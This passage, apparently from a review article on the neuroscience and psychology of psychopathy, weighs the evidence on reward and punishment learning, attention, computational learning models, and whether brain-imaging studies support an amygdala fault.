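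Several groups have since found more activity in the ventral striatum of psychopathic people, but they disagree about which traits are responsible. According to *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits*, Hosking and colleagues linked it to interpersonal and affective traits, Geurts and colleagues to impulsive and antisocial ones, and Pujara and colleagues to all of them. *Psychopathic traits modulate brain responses to drug cues in incarcerated offenders* explains that Pujara and colleagues measured the difference in activity between winning and losing money. A large difference could come from a strong response to winning or a weak response to losing, so this measure cannot show which response is unusual.

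People's choices offer less support than the scans do. In *Higher Trait Psychopathy Is Associated with Increased Risky Decision-Making*, a follow-up to Buckholtz's work, about 28 people made risky or safe choices in two rounds. On average they chose the risky option 24% of the time in the first round and 18% in the second. People with more psychopathic traits took more risks only in the second round (r = 0.45). If risky rewards had simply attracted them more, they should have taken more risks from the start. It looks more as if they failed to become cautious when the others did.

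The offenders in De Brito's study also played a betting game that showed them the odds. The psychopathic men did not stake more of their points than the healthy men or rush to take early bets, which is hard to reconcile with an unusually strong appetite for winning. They also took longer to decide, averaging 3.6 seconds against 2.6 for the healthy men, and still chose the less likely outcome more often. In an earlier experiment that De Brito and colleagues cite, psychopathic men with little anxiety were less willing than comparable prisoners to wait for a larger reward when the task involved punishments as well as rewards, but not when it involved rewards alone.

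Arnett, Smith and Newman (1997) tried to distinguish between the explanations directly. They used a model by the British psychologist Jeffrey Gray, in which one brain system drives people towards rewards and another stops them when they might be punished. Psychopathic people might have a strong reward system, a weak punishment system, or difficulty modulating their responses once they are pursuing a goal. In a later summary of this work and the 1986 game, Newman's group reported that psychopathic offenders had weak skin responses to signals of punishment while they were pursuing a reward, but not when avoiding punishment took priority. A weak punishment system should produce weak skin responses in both situations, whereas a strong reward system or poor modulation could explain the difference.

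### Missing what lies outside the goal

Newman's preferred explanation is the response modulation hypothesis. In its present form, it holds that most people notice important information even when it is unrelated to what they are doing. A man looking for a house number from his car will notice a child stepping off the kerb. A psychopathic person who has fixed his attention on the house numbers is more likely to miss the child. He can be as afraid of an accident as anyone else, but only if he notices the danger.

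This hypothesis can explain some of the older results. In Lykken's maze, avoiding the shocks was secondary to learning the maze. In Newman and Kosson's version without winnings, avoiding losses was the only goal. The five-second pause gave the card players time to shift their attention from the next card to the previous one.

In 2010, Newman's group separated attention from reward by measuring the startle blink in 125 male prisoners who were at risk of a shock and had nothing to win. The psychopathic prisoners blinked as hard as the others when the task made them attend to the warning, but less hard when it made them attend to something else. The results were much the same when the researchers used only the interpersonal and affective traits to measure psychopathy, so this experiment, unlike the card game, revealed a weakness linked to the callous side of psychopathy.

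Baskin-Sommers, Curtin and Newman (2011), in *Specifying the Attentional Selection That Moderates the Fearlessness of Psychopathic Offenders*, tested 87 more prisoners to find out when attention matters. On each trial the men saw a coloured box and a letter, one slightly before the other. A red box meant a shock might follow, and a green one meant they were safe. In some blocks the men reported the colour of the box, and in others they reported whether the letter was a capital.

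| What the men had to report | What appeared first | Startle response to threat in psychopathic men |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the box | Box | Normal |
| Colour of the box | Letter | Normal |
| Case of the letter | Box | Normal overall |
| Case of the letter | Letter | Weak |

The psychopathic men were less startled only when they were already concentrating on the letter as the warning appeared. If the warning came first, they generally responded to it, even though they did not need it for the task. The exceptions were men with both high psychopathy scores and good working memory, who seemed able to keep the letter in mind and ignore the warning.

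This is good evidence against a simple lack of fear, because the same men reacted normally to the same threat a few minutes earlier or later. A strong attraction to reward does not explain it well either, since spotting a capital letter is not very rewarding.

In 2013 Newman's group repeated the experiment in a brain scanner with 24 psychopathic prisoners and 25 others. The right amygdala's response differed less between danger and safety in the psychopathic men, but again only when the letter appeared first and their task concerned the letter. In the same condition, parts of the left lateral prefrontal cortex, which helps people concentrate on a task, were more active in the psychopathic men. The more active these parts were, the less the amygdala responded to the threat, with correlations between −0.44 and −0.73. The researchers concluded that excessive concentration blocks processing of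 the threat before the amygdala can respond to it.

The scans don't establish that order of events. If a threat barely registered in the amygdala, it would also leave a man's concentration undisturbed, and the pattern of activity might look the same. Blair has similarly argued that a weak amygdala may cause the attention problem. Another problem is that in many of the conditions, the amygdala did not respond significantly more to danger than to safety even in the comparison group of prisoners who were not psychopathic. Earlier startle results make the finding more believable, but they come from the same laboratory and the same task.

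Evidence from other laboratories is harder to interpret. In 2012 Stuart White and colleagues showed fearful faces to young people with callous-unemotional traits while they judged whether two lines were parallel. Their amygdala response was weaker than other young people's when the judgement was easy, but not when it was hard. White's team reasonably thought that this counted against the attention account, which predicts that these young people would miss the faces most when they were concentrating hardest. Newman's group replied, also reasonably, that a hard task leaves nobody with much attention to spare, so the difference between the groups disappears.

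Hoppenbrouwers, Munneke and colleagues (2017) reported in *Fearful Faces do Not Lead to Faster Attentional Deployment* that fearful faces did not speed up attention in people with elevated psychopathic traits. This result is consistent with both Newman's account, in which attention is at fault, and Blair's, in which the faces have little emotional effect.

Training could provide a better test, because if exercises that improve attention also restored fear, it would be hard to argue that the capacity for fear was missing. *Fearlessness in Psychopathy*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison page by the laboratory that ran many of these experiments, cites a 2015 study by Baskin-Sommers, Curtin and Newman as preliminary evidence that such exercises can reduce the fear deficit and related problems with self-control. It is too early to treat the exercises as a therapy, but this line of research is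 more hopeful than one that assumes psychopathic people cannot feel fear.

### How large the effect is

In *The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy*, Smith and Lilienfeld (2015) pooled 94 samples with 7,340 participants. They found a correlation of 0.20 between psychopathy and poor response modulation, equivalent to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between groups. The correlation held for both dimensions of psychopathy and for tasks with no emotional content, which a theory about fear would not obviously predict.

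Smith and Lilienfeld were still sceptical of the hypothesis. The size of the effect depended on the task, how researchers measured psychopathy, and the participants' anxiety and race. Two checks for missing studies both showed signs of publication bias, so the true correlation may be below 0.20. Smith and Lilienfeld also judged that the hypothesis conflicts with several findings that other researchers have replicated and is unlikely to explain psychopathy as a whole.

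Newman's side replied that the analysis confused the hypothesis with the tasks used to test it, and that it misread what the hypothesis predicts about passive avoidance. They also accused Smith and Lilienfeld of favouring the low-fear account. The complaint about tasks is fair in principle. If some tasks don't get people to concentrate on a goal before the important information arrives, including them will make the effect look smaller than it is. But the hypothesis has also changed since 1980, from a failure to hold back responses to a narrow focus of attention, which makes it easy to dismiss an unfavourable result as a test of the wrong version.

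A correlation of 0.20 is not evidence for the attention account over competing accounts, because the 2016 review by Hoppenbrouwers, Bulten and Brazil found almost the same correlation, 0.21, for weak automatic responses to threat. Each accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people.

Psychopathic people may just be bad at stopping themselves. Gillespie, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Psychopathy and response inhibition*, examined this by pooling 17 studies with 1,394 adults. In some, people pressed a button for a common signal and had to hold back at a rare one. In others, a stop signal meant they had to cancel a press they had already begun. Gillespie's team excluded tasks with rewards and punishments and tasks that people had to learn by trial and error, including Newman and Kosson's. Psychopathic people were slightly worse at stopping, with a correlation of −0.143 between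 psychopathy and performance (95% confidence interval −0.250 to −0.034).

So there is a small difficulty even when there is nothing to win and nothing to learn. We cannot use the difference between 0.14 and Smith and Lilienfeld's 0.20 to estimate how much a competing reward adds, because the confidence interval around 0.14 includes 0.20. Experiments that change only the goal provide better evidence, but there are not many of them.

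The attention account is weakest for experiments in which people had little else to attend to. In Blair's 1997 study, prisoners looked straight at pictures of people in distress, and the psychopathic ones still sweated less than the others. In Birbaumer's study, psychopathic men knew which faces came before the pain but did not sweat when they saw them. Attention could explain why a man absorbed in robbing a till fails to notice the cashier's terror, but it is less helpful in explaining a mugger who watches his victim's face closely to see whether she is frightened enough to hand over her bag.

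## Reversal learning and models of which step fails

In Newman's card game the odds worsen gradually, so a player who carries on too long may never have known the odds. In a reversal task, the experimenter waits until the player reliably chooses the rewarded option, then swaps the rewarded and punished options without warning.

Suppose picture A wins a point and picture B loses one. A player tries B and loses, then chooses A five times and wins each time. The outcomes then swap. He chooses A again, because it still looks better, and loses. Each loss lowers the value he gives A until it falls below the value he gave B at the start. He then tries B, wins and stays with it.

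The table applies the update rule to three players who always choose the picture they currently value more. The ordinary player has a learning rate of 0.5, and the slow learner has a rate of 0.2. The unworried player also has a rate of 0.5, but he weighs a lost point only a fifth as much as a point won.

| Losses on A since the swap | Ordinary player | Slow learner | Unworried player |
|---|---|---|---|
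| 0 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 1 | −0.02 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| 2 | −0.51 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 3 | switched | −0.14 | −0.05 |
| 4 | switched | −0.32 | −0.13 |
| Value of B | −0.50 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

All three players make one mistake before the swap. Afterwards, the ordinary player takes two losses before switching, while the slow learner and the unworried player take four each. An experimenter who saw only their choices could not tell those two apart. Doing well before the swap doesn't show that someone learns at a normal speed, because a single loss is enough to put any of these players off B. Relearning is the harder test because the player has to undo a strong expectation.

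### Relearning in psychopathic men

In 2002 Derek Mitchell, Blair and colleagues gave psychopathic and non-psychopathic prisoners a task of this kind. The psychopathic men learned the original rule but had trouble when the right and wrong answers switched. They did as well as the other prisoners when they had to shift their attention to a different feature of the pictures, so they were not simply rigid. In a gambling game, they also failed to move away from the risky packs of cards as play went on.

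Budhani, Richell and Blair made the task less predictable in 2006. Choosing the correct picture usually won but sometimes lost, so one loss did not prove that the correct picture had changed. Psychopathic men again learned normally at first but made more mistakes after the swap.

The results in children are milder. In 2001, Blair and colleagues found no reversal problem in boys with psychopathic tendencies, using the same task that Mitchell later gave to adults. In 2005, Budhani and Blair did find one, but it depended on how obvious the change was. The problem may grow with age, or the men in prison may have been more severe cases than the boys.

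Poor reversal learning may not be specific to psychopathy. In De Brito's study, whose passive avoidance results were inconclusive, violent offenders also adapted poorly when the rewarded and punished options changed, and those with psychopathy did no worse than those without it.

Instructions also seem to matter. In 2013 Inti Brazil and colleagues found that psychopathic offenders had trouble with reversal when experimenters had told them there was a pattern to learn, but not when they picked up the pattern without being told. If that is right, the men's basic updating worked, and they had trouble deliberately using what they learned. This result is hard to explain with any theory in which the link between an act and its outcome never forms.

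### Brain responses to punished mistakes

If psychopathic people hardly register punishment, their brains should respond less to a loss. Several scanning studies have found something else.

In 2008 Elizabeth Finger, Blair and colleagues scanned 42 young people during a reversal task: 14 with psychopathic traits and serious behaviour problems, 14 with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and 14 with neither. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex dropped after a punished mistake in the two comparison groups, but did not drop in the same way in the group with psychopathic traits. In Blair's model this region represents how good a choice is expected to be, so activity that stays up after a punished mistake could mean that the person still expects the bad choice to turn out well.

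In 2015, Sarah Gregory and colleagues scanned 12 male violent offenders with both antisocial personality disorder and psychopathy, 20 with the disorder alone, and 18 men with no criminal record. When the psychopathic men made punished mistakes after a swap, their posterior cingulate cortex and anterior insula responded more than in the other two groups. Part of their temporal lobe responded less to correct, rewarded choices.

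Gregory's team took this as evidence against the idea that such men are simply insensitive to punishment. With only 12 psychopathic men, the exact regions could easily change in another sample, but slow learning could explain the direction of the result. In the table above, the ordinary player expects almost nothing from A by his second loss, so his prediction error is −0.98. The slow learner still expects to win, so he is more surprised and his error is −1.34. The unworried player's error is only −0.58. A strong response to repeated losses therefore fits slow updating better than indifference to losing, provided that these regions respond to surprise at all.

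In 2013, Stuart White and colleagues looked for prediction errors in brain activity by scanning 20 young people with disruptive behaviour disorders and 18 without as they played a passive avoidance game. They used a learning model to estimate what each player expected on every trial. In those with behaviour disorders, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed expected value less closely than in the others. Their caudate, part of the striatum, responded less to outcomes that were better than expected and more to outcomes that were worse.

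Zhang, Aloi and colleagues (2023) later used the same sort of game with many more people. In *Dysfunction in differential reward-punishment responsiveness in conduct disorder*, they scanned 178 adolescents, 101 of whom had conduct disorder. The adolescents saw each of four shapes 27 times. Pressing a button usually won one or five dollars of play money for two of the shapes and usually lost one or five dollars for the other two. Those with conduct disorder responded correctly 69% of the time, compared with 78% for the others. Their callous-unemotional traits had no detectable effect on how well they played.

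The striatum normally responds more to winning than to losing. In the scans, this difference was smaller in adolescents with conduct disorder, and smaller still among the more callous of them. Zhang's team, which included Blair, argued that this counts against theories that callous young people are unusually attracted to rewards or attend too much to them.

That argument is reasonable but incomplete, because the gap between the adolescents' responses to winning and losing could be smaller either because they responded weakly to winning or because they responded strongly to losing. About 80% of those with conduct disorder also had ADHD, which might explain the difference between the groups, though it explains the link with callousness less well. Zhang and colleagues also say that their version of the game was poorly suited to measuring prediction errors, so the study cannot confirm White's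 result.

Other evidence suggests that responses to both reward and punishment may be involved. *A neurocognitive model of early onset persistent and desistant antisocial behavior* (van de Groep, Bos and colleagues, 2023) describes a Dutch study of 17-year-olds whom the police had first arrested as children. Those who were still antisocial had a weaker response to reward in the ventral striatum and a stronger response to loss in the amygdala. Young people with more callous-unemotional traits responded less to reward. These findings don't seem to show insensitivity to punishment, but much of the evidence concerns antisocial behaviour in general.

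### Slow learning, weak losses and a habit of acting

A model can keep apart faults that look alike in a simple count of mistakes. The usual way is to split the learning rate in two:

- if the outcome is better than expected, V ← V + α⁺(r − V)
- if the outcome is worse than expected, V ← V + α⁻(r − V)

The outcome can also have two parts, r = G − λL, where G is the gain, L is the loss and λ (lambda) is the person's sensitivity to losses. Finally, some people tend to press a button whatever they expect from it. If not pressing is worth 0, a bias to act, b, enters the choice formula like this:

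P(press) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V + b)))

In a simple example, a button has always won one point, so V = 1. It then starts to win one point on half of the presses and lose two points on the other half. With normal sensitivity to losses, each press is now worth −0.5 on average. If losses count for only 0.3 of their normal weight, a press is worth 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

| Learner | Both learning rates | Loss sensitivity λ | Presses until V falls below zero | Where V settles |
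|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 1 | 4 | −0.5 |
| Slow | 0.05 | 1 | 22 | −0.5 |
| Weak loss sensitivity | 0.3 | 0.3 | never | 0.2 |

The figures are averages, and luck would move any one learner's result above or below them. The slow learner would eventually learn to avoid the button if the experiment ran long enough. More practice would not help the learner with weak loss sensitivity, but he would start to avoid the button if each loss exceeded about 3.3 points, compared with a little over one point for the ordinary learner. An experimenter can therefore test for slow learning by extending the game, and for weak loss sensitivity by varying the size of the losses, as Blair's team did in 2004.

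A bias to act makes a person press more for pictures that win as well as those that lose, whereas someone who merely disregards losses has no reason to press more for winning pictures. With β = 2, someone who correctly values the button at −0.5 presses it 27% of the time. Adding a bias of 0.5 to that value raises the rate to 50%, though he has learned exactly as much.

The separation is less clean when the two learning rates differ. A learner with full loss sensitivity, α⁺ = 0.3 and α⁻ = 0.06 raises his expectation quickly after wins and lowers it slowly after losses. His expectation settles at about 0.5, so he never stops pressing the button, even though he minds each loss as much as anyone does. This happens when an act sometimes wins and sometimes loses, as most crimes do. If an act has the same outcome every time, a low α⁻ only delays learning.

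Researchers who fit these models to real choices run into the same difficulty. In *Punishments Enhance Reward Learning by Modulating Striatal Prediction Errors*, Carvalheiro, Queirazza and colleagues (2026) tried adding a sensitivity parameter to a model with two learning rates and could not separate its effect from those of the other parameters. They also found that healthy people learned faster from wins in blocks of the game that included losses than in blocks with only wins. A learning rate therefore depends partly on the task, so it would be a mistake to treat an estimate from one experiment as a fixed trait of the person.

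### Fitted models in ordinary children and students

Pauli, Brazil and colleagues (2023) give the best picture of normal development in *Action initiation and punishment learning differ from childhood to adolescence*. They tested 742 people aged 9 to 18 across Europe, none with a psychiatric diagnosis. Each player saw eight objects ten times each. Pressing a button always won points for four of the objects and always lost points for the other four, in the same amounts that Blair had used with psychopathic men.

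Older players learned faster from punishment and had less of a bias to act, but how fast they learned from reward did not change with age. On this evidence, a 10-year-old who presses too often may be doing so because of a bias to act, rather than to chase rewards.

A slow punishment learning rate in a callous child might be a delay in something that normally develops late, and comparing groups of even slightly different ages could create or hide a difference. Pauli's team also gave up on measuring sensitivity to the size of wins and losses, because when they simulated players with known sensitivities and fitted the model to the simulated choices, the estimates correlated only 0.11 with the true values.

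Oba, Katahira and Ohira (2019), in *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy*, applied a similar model to psychopathic traits. From 411 Japanese students who filled in a questionnaire, they chose 21 with high scores for callousness and manipulation and 22 with low scores, leaving out very anxious people. The students had to learn when to press a button and when to hold back, sometimes to win ten yen and sometimes to avoid losing ten. The right response worked 80% of the time.

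Everyone found it hard to win by not pressing. The students made mistakes on 38% of these trials, compared with 11% of the trials where they had to press to win. The two groups made about the same number of mistakes.

In the model, the high scorers learned more slowly from escaping a loss than the low scorers did, with learning rates of 0.33 and 0.49. When someone expects to lose money and loses nothing, the outcome is better than expected, and the relief teaches him that what he did was safe. A theory of weak punishment would predict a different result, and the groups learned from losing money at the same slow rate (about 0.16 and 0.15). Adding separate sensitivities to gains and losses did not improve the model, so Oba's team found no sign that losses mattered less to the high scorers.

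The difference was modest (p = 0.036), and a second experiment with 55 students did not clearly replicate it. In that experiment, the correlation between callous traits and learning from relief was only −0.06. Oba and colleagues report that the link reappeared among students with few impulsive traits, but they tested many combinations of traits and parameters, some of which would look significant by chance. Of the 21 simple correlations between traits and model parameters, one was significant, about as many as chance alone would produce, and it linked callous traits to faster learning from wins.

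### Learning whether to trust an adviser

Reversal tasks also test whether people notice that the world has become less predictable, which is when a high learning rate is most useful.

Driessen, Diaconescu and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting how psychopathic traits are linked to learning in different contexts*, tested 86 Dutch adults, chosen from a pool of 1,519 to include many with very high or very low psychopathic traits. In each of 160 rounds, participants watched a video of a man recommending a colour, then guessed whether a card would be blue or green and bet up to ten points. The cards were predictable only some of the time, and so was the man's advice, but the two changed at different times.

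People with more psychopathic traits did worse when the adviser's honesty was changing (a correlation of −0.24), but not significantly worse when the cards were changing. They followed the advice as often as other people and bet as much, so they were equally confident despite making more mistakes. In the model, people with more antisocial traits relied less on their estimate of how quickly the adviser's honesty was changing.

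Driessen and colleagues rightly call these findings exploratory. They did not correct for the number of tests, and the link between antisocial traits and accuracy did not hold up in a second kind of analysis. A simpler version of the model, in which people do not track the rate of change, fitted the choices just as well, so the quantity linked to antisocial traits may not describe anything the players were doing. The cards also showed directly whether a guess was right, while the players had to infer whether the adviser was honest. People with psychopathic traits may have trouble with indirect evidence of any kind, not just evidence about people.

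The electrical recordings gave a clearer result. Electrodes over the front of the scalp picked up theta waves, a slow rhythm that was stronger after wrong guesses than after right ones. The rhythm was weaker in people with more psychopathic traits (−0.39), and this held for both callous and impulsive traits. However, it was no stronger in the unpredictable phases, so it probably reflects the response to feedback in general. The participants were healthy and functioned well, and nobody knows whether the result would be the same in prisoners.

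### People who never find out what causes the loss

The models so far assume that the learner knows which act to blame. A driver whose car breaks down the day after he changed the oil and filled the tank may be furious and still not know which of the two to avoid next time. If he blames the wrong one, even a good update rule will change the wrong value.

In *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning* (2021), Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee, McNally and colleagues in Sydney used a game to find out how often this happens. The players were 135 psychology students, who traded with two planets by clicking on them. Each click had an even chance of winning 100 points. After six minutes, clicking on one planet began to bring a pirate ship a fifth of the time, and the pirates usually took a fifth of the player's points. Clicking on the other planet brought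 a different, harmless ship just as often. Players could keep earning and lose almost nothing by staying with the safe planet.

Only 43 of the students learned to do this. The other 92 went on clicking both planets and on average gained nothing.

The 92 students disliked losing points as much as the 43 did, and they liked winning points slightly less. They also knew which ship was dangerous, but they had failed to learn which planet brought it. Questionnaires on impulsiveness, anxiety and other traits did not distinguish the two groups, but students' beliefs about which planet led to attacks predicted their group correctly 85% of the time.

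Players' beliefs could match their behaviour without causing it. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues therefore added a step in *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* (2023). After three rounds with the pirates, they told players exactly which planet was attracting the pirates, and let them continue only once they had passed a test on it. Across three experiments, 404 students fell into three groups.

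| Group | Avoided the bad planet before the explanation | Avoided it afterwards | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | Yes | Yes | 104 |
| Unaware | No | Yes | 191 |
| Compulsive | No | Hardly | 109 |

The Unaware students did not change their behavior for three rounds, then after the explanation they avoided the planet as well as the Sensitive students did. They had wanted to keep their points all along. Every player got the explanation, so there was no comparison group, but such an abrupt change is hard to attribute to practice.

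The Compulsive students are harder to explain. As a group, they still blamed the safe planet to some extent even after passing the test, but many of them corrected their beliefs and kept clicking. They also had less reason to stop than the Unaware students. In the last round before the explanation, the Compulsive students in the standard version of the game were gaining points on average, while the Unaware students were losing them. However, this explained only about 5% of the difference between the groups.

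Students learned to avoid the planet better when clicking on it brought pirates 40% of the time than when it did so 10% of the time. This was true even when the researchers made the rarer attacks take four times as much, so that the average loss was the same. Rare punishment also produced more Compulsive players, whom the explanation did not help. Delaying the ship by up to three seconds made no difference.

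The proportions are best taken as rough estimates, because the students played online for course credit and the researchers excluded nearly half of them for failing attention checks. *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2025) found the same three groups among 267 people from 24 countries, so the pattern is not limited to Australian students.

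### The exchange with Jarvis and Chong

Huw Jarvis and Trevor Chong replied with a much simpler model. They adapted a theory from *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency for learning*, in which the brain keeps separate tallies of the reasons for and against an act. They reproduced the behaviour of all three groups and the effect of rare punishment by varying a single number, the weight given to the reasons against. They reproduced the Compulsive students' indifference to the explanation by making their simulated players ten times as consistent in choosing whatever already looked best.

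The model is impressively simple, but it puts the fault in a different place, because it assumes that players have the same knowledge and differ in how much they act on it. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and McNally (2023), in *Reply to Jarvis and Chong*, pointed out that this doesn't explain why the Unaware students couldn't say which planet was bad, if they knew and merely gave it little weight. The model also treats the explanation as changing how people choose, when it plainly changed what many of them believed.

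Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and McNally also allow that people may become conscious of a danger only after the brain has applied the weight. A low weight would then explain both the clicking and the wrong answers. Data on choices alone will not settle this, because two models can produce the same learning curve for different reasons. For now, the Sydney account has the advantage because it explains people's answers as well as their choices.

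### Three meanings of punishment insensitivity

A person may keep doing something that brings punishment for at least three reasons. He may not mind the punishment enough, he may mind it and know what causes it but fail to stop, or he may not know that his own act is causing it. *Why don't some of us learn from punishment?*, an article by the Sydney researchers for general readers, describes the first two as the popular explanations. A driver might think that arriving on time is worth a speeding ticket, or might speed out of habit and regret it. The experiments add the third explanation, which would apply to a driver who has not connected the ticket with his speed.

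The researchers did not select participants for psychopathy or measure it, so these experiments do not show that psychopathic offenders are unaware of what causes their losses. "Punishment insensitivity" is still a poor name for a trait, because 68% of the ordinary students in the 2021 experiment would have been called insensitive, though they disliked the punishment as much as everyone else. Before attributing an offender's mistakes to callousness or a lack of fear, a researcher would have to ask him which response caused the loss, then tell him and see whether he stops making it. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues noted in 2021 that researchers rarely do this with clinical groups.

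The fear conditioning experiments don't show whether psychopathic people know which of their actions lead to punishment, because someone can learn a warning sign without learning what they did to bring it on. Birbaumer's psychopathic men knew which faces came before pain, but the students who kept clicking also knew which ship came before an attack.

People may fail to learn from a punishment because they don't know what caused it, but this explanation is more plausible for some punishments than for others. Arrests are rare and usually come long after the crime, and a burglar can easily blame one on bad luck or an informer. A child who hits a playmate hears crying nearly every time, and an adult usually points out the connection. Frequent punishment and a clear explanation both helped the students, so if a child still doesn't learn from a victim's tears, the more likely reason is that the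 child doesn't mind them.

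## How well the evidence supports an amygdala fault

The experiments described so far modestly support the idea that psychopathic people, especially those with high Factor 1 scores, respond weakly to threats and to other people's distress. They are much weaker evidence about the fault's location in the brain, because a fault in any of several regions, or in attention, could weaken the same responses.

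Blair's theory attributes psychopathy to a fault in the amygdala, but the evidence has not supported two of its predictions well. If he is right, scans of psychopathic people should show a smaller or less active amygdala, and people who have lost the amygdala to disease should resemble psychopaths in some ways.

### Opposite results three millimetres apart

Scanning studies usually give the location of a difference as three coordinates, in millimetres, on a standard brain. To combine studies, researchers plot all the reported points and look for places where they cluster more than they would by chance.

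Poeppl, Donges and colleagues (2018), in *A view behind the mask of sanity*, pooled 753 points from 28 studies. In psychopathy, they found lower activity in the basolateral part of the right amygdala, peaking at (30, 2, −18), as Blair would expect. Deming and Koenigs (2020), in *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy*, used a different method on 460 points from 25 studies. They found higher activity in a region that included the right amygdala and peaked at (30, 4, −20), less than 3 mm away. They confirmed none of the earlier results, and they also found an increase in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex where Poeppl's team had found a decrease.

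*Mapping the psychopathic brain* (Dugré and De Brito, 2025), the third attempt, covers 27 comparisons of psychopathic people with others and 19 samples in which researchers correlated brain activity with psychopathy scores. In an early version with 23 studies, the points did not cluster significantly in the amygdala or anywhere else. No spot in the brain appeared in more than two of the 23 studies.

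| Analysis | Studies | Points | Right amygdala in psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poeppl and colleagues | 28 | 753 | Less active |
| Deming and Koenigs | 25 | 460 | More active |
| Early version of the 2025 analysis | 23 | 399 | No significant clustering |

Deming and Koenigs attribute the contradiction partly to differences in method. They counted only results for total psychopathy scores, while Poeppl's team also included results for particular traits. They also suspected that a few studies with many points accounted for the earlier result, although Poeppl's team had grouped the points by participants to prevent this. The earlier amygdala result was also fragile. When Poeppl's team analysed only decreases in activity, the amygdala cluster shrank to six voxels (the small cubes that make up a brain scan), compared with 57 in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex.

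All three analyses also had to leave out studies that looked only at brain regions chosen in advance. Deming and Koenigs counted 68 of these, compared with 50 that searched the whole brain. Many of the studies designed to test the amygdala are therefore missing. Including them would give a fuller picture, but it might also make the evidence for an amygdala fault look stronger than it is, because researchers who measure only the amygdala have a strong reason to want a result there.

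### How null results disappear

It is surprising that an amygdala fault became the standard account when the results are this mixed. Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?*, offer one explanation, which is that reviews reported null results much less often than the original studies did. In 38 studies of the size and shape of brain regions in people assessed with the PCL-R, 64% of the 791 comparisons showed no significant difference. In 45 reviews of the same research, only 9% of the 1,001 results were null.

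Jalava and colleagues call this coding bias, meaning that reviewers pick out the positive findings from the studies they read. Some of it may be innocent, since a reviewer with limited space will naturally mention the one region that differed and skip the six that did not. But a reader who sees only the reviews will think the findings are far more consistent than they are. Reviews that recommended using brain scans in court or in treatment were no more accurate than the others. This matters because lawyers have presented scans of psychopathic defendants since a murder case in 2009.

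Reviews underreport null results most severely for the amygdala. Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, a philosopher of science who worked on the 2021 study, writes in *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem* that reviews focused on this region reported nulls only 2.6% of the time. Larsen compares this with a 2022 review of amygdala findings by Deming, Heilicher and Koenigs, which put the true rate of nulls for structural scans at about 70%.

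The evidence is no stronger for the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the other main region in Blair's model. *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex*, a 2024 review by Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, collected 1,573 tests from 101 studies of this region and two neighbouring ones. Of these tests, 85.4% were null, and the significant results were widely scattered. If psychopathy had no connection with these regions, about 5% of the tests, or 79, would still be significant by chance, but about 230 were. The excess could come from small real differences, or from researchers trying several analyses and publishing the one that gave a significant result.

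Larsen (2025) concludes that three decades of scanning have produced no reliable evidence linking psychopathy to brain abnormalities of any kind. He suspects that drug use, medication or head injuries explain many of the scattered positive results. This is a fair summary of the scans, though he is not a neutral judge, because he worked on two of the critical reviews. If psychopathic people reliably behave differently from other people, their brains must still differ in some way, but the difference need not show up as a smaller or less active region.

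### Small studies and mixed groups

Defenders of a brain-based account can reply that most of the studies were too small. If psychopathic men differed from others by 0.45 standard deviations, about the size of the link between Factor 1 and bodily responses to threat, a study with 25 men in each group would miss the difference about two-thirds of the time. That is close to the 64% of null results that Jalava and colleagues found. Deming and colleagues also found slightly fewer null results in studies with more statistical power, as one would expect if the difference were real.

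Low power explains null results well, but it doesn't explain well why some studies find significant differences in opposite directions. In the same example, fewer than one study in a thousand would find a significant difference in the wrong direction. If the amygdala were generally underactive in psychopathy, small studies should find many null results, some decreases in activity and hardly any increases.

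Mixed groups could explain the contradictions. If the amygdala responds weakly in primary psychopaths and strongly in anxious, secondary ones, results will differ depending on whom each study recruited. The same would happen if the amygdala's response were related to Factor 1 but not to Factor 2. This is plausible, but scans have not supported it so far. In the early version of their analysis, Dugré and De Brito looked separately at interpersonal and affective traits (12 studies) and at the antisocial lifestyle (10 studies), and again the points did not cluster anywhere.

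*Associations of brain structure with psychopathy* (Pieperhoff, Hofhansel and colleagues, 2025) also separated the two factors. It compared 39 German men who had PCL-R scores of at least 20 with 39 men of similar age from the general public. The psychopathic group's brains were 1.45% smaller overall, mainly in the cortex, but the team could not attribute the difference to any particular area. Within the psychopathic group, men with higher Factor 2 scores had smaller volumes in parts of the thalamus and brainstem. Factor 1 scores were not significantly related to the volume of any region, and the amygdala tended, if anything, to be larger in men who scored higher.

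Blair's theory is mainly about the traits in Factor 1, so this result is some evidence against it. However, 39 men are too few to rule out a modest relationship, and a normal-sized amygdala might still work badly. The researchers also did not match the groups for intelligence or drug use, so the smaller brains may have nothing to do with psychopathy. *Source-based morphometry analyses yield associations between large-scale structural brain networks* (2026) found that adolescents in custody with more psychopathic traits had deficits that included the amygdala, but also much of the rest of the brain.

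### A network instead of a region

Dugré and De Brito argue instead that the points are scattered because different studies have picked up different parts of one network. They used scans of 1,000 healthy people to see which other regions rise and fall in activity together with each reported point. The resulting maps overlapped in up to 20 of the 23 studies in the early version. The shared network included the anterior cingulate, the anterior insula, the thalamus and part of the striatum. The amygdala was not one of its main hubs, so even if the network account is right, it gives little support to the claim that psychopathy starts there.

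The account may be wrong, because its method resembles lesion network mapping, which many neuroscientists now distrust. In lesion network mapping, researchers look up the sites of brain injuries in a similar map of healthy connections. In January 2026, Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues argued that this produces nearly the same network whatever the condition. According to VU Amsterdam, van den Heuvel's university, even randomly generated brain changes lead to the same general network. The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* reports that more than 200 published studies depend on lesion network mapping.

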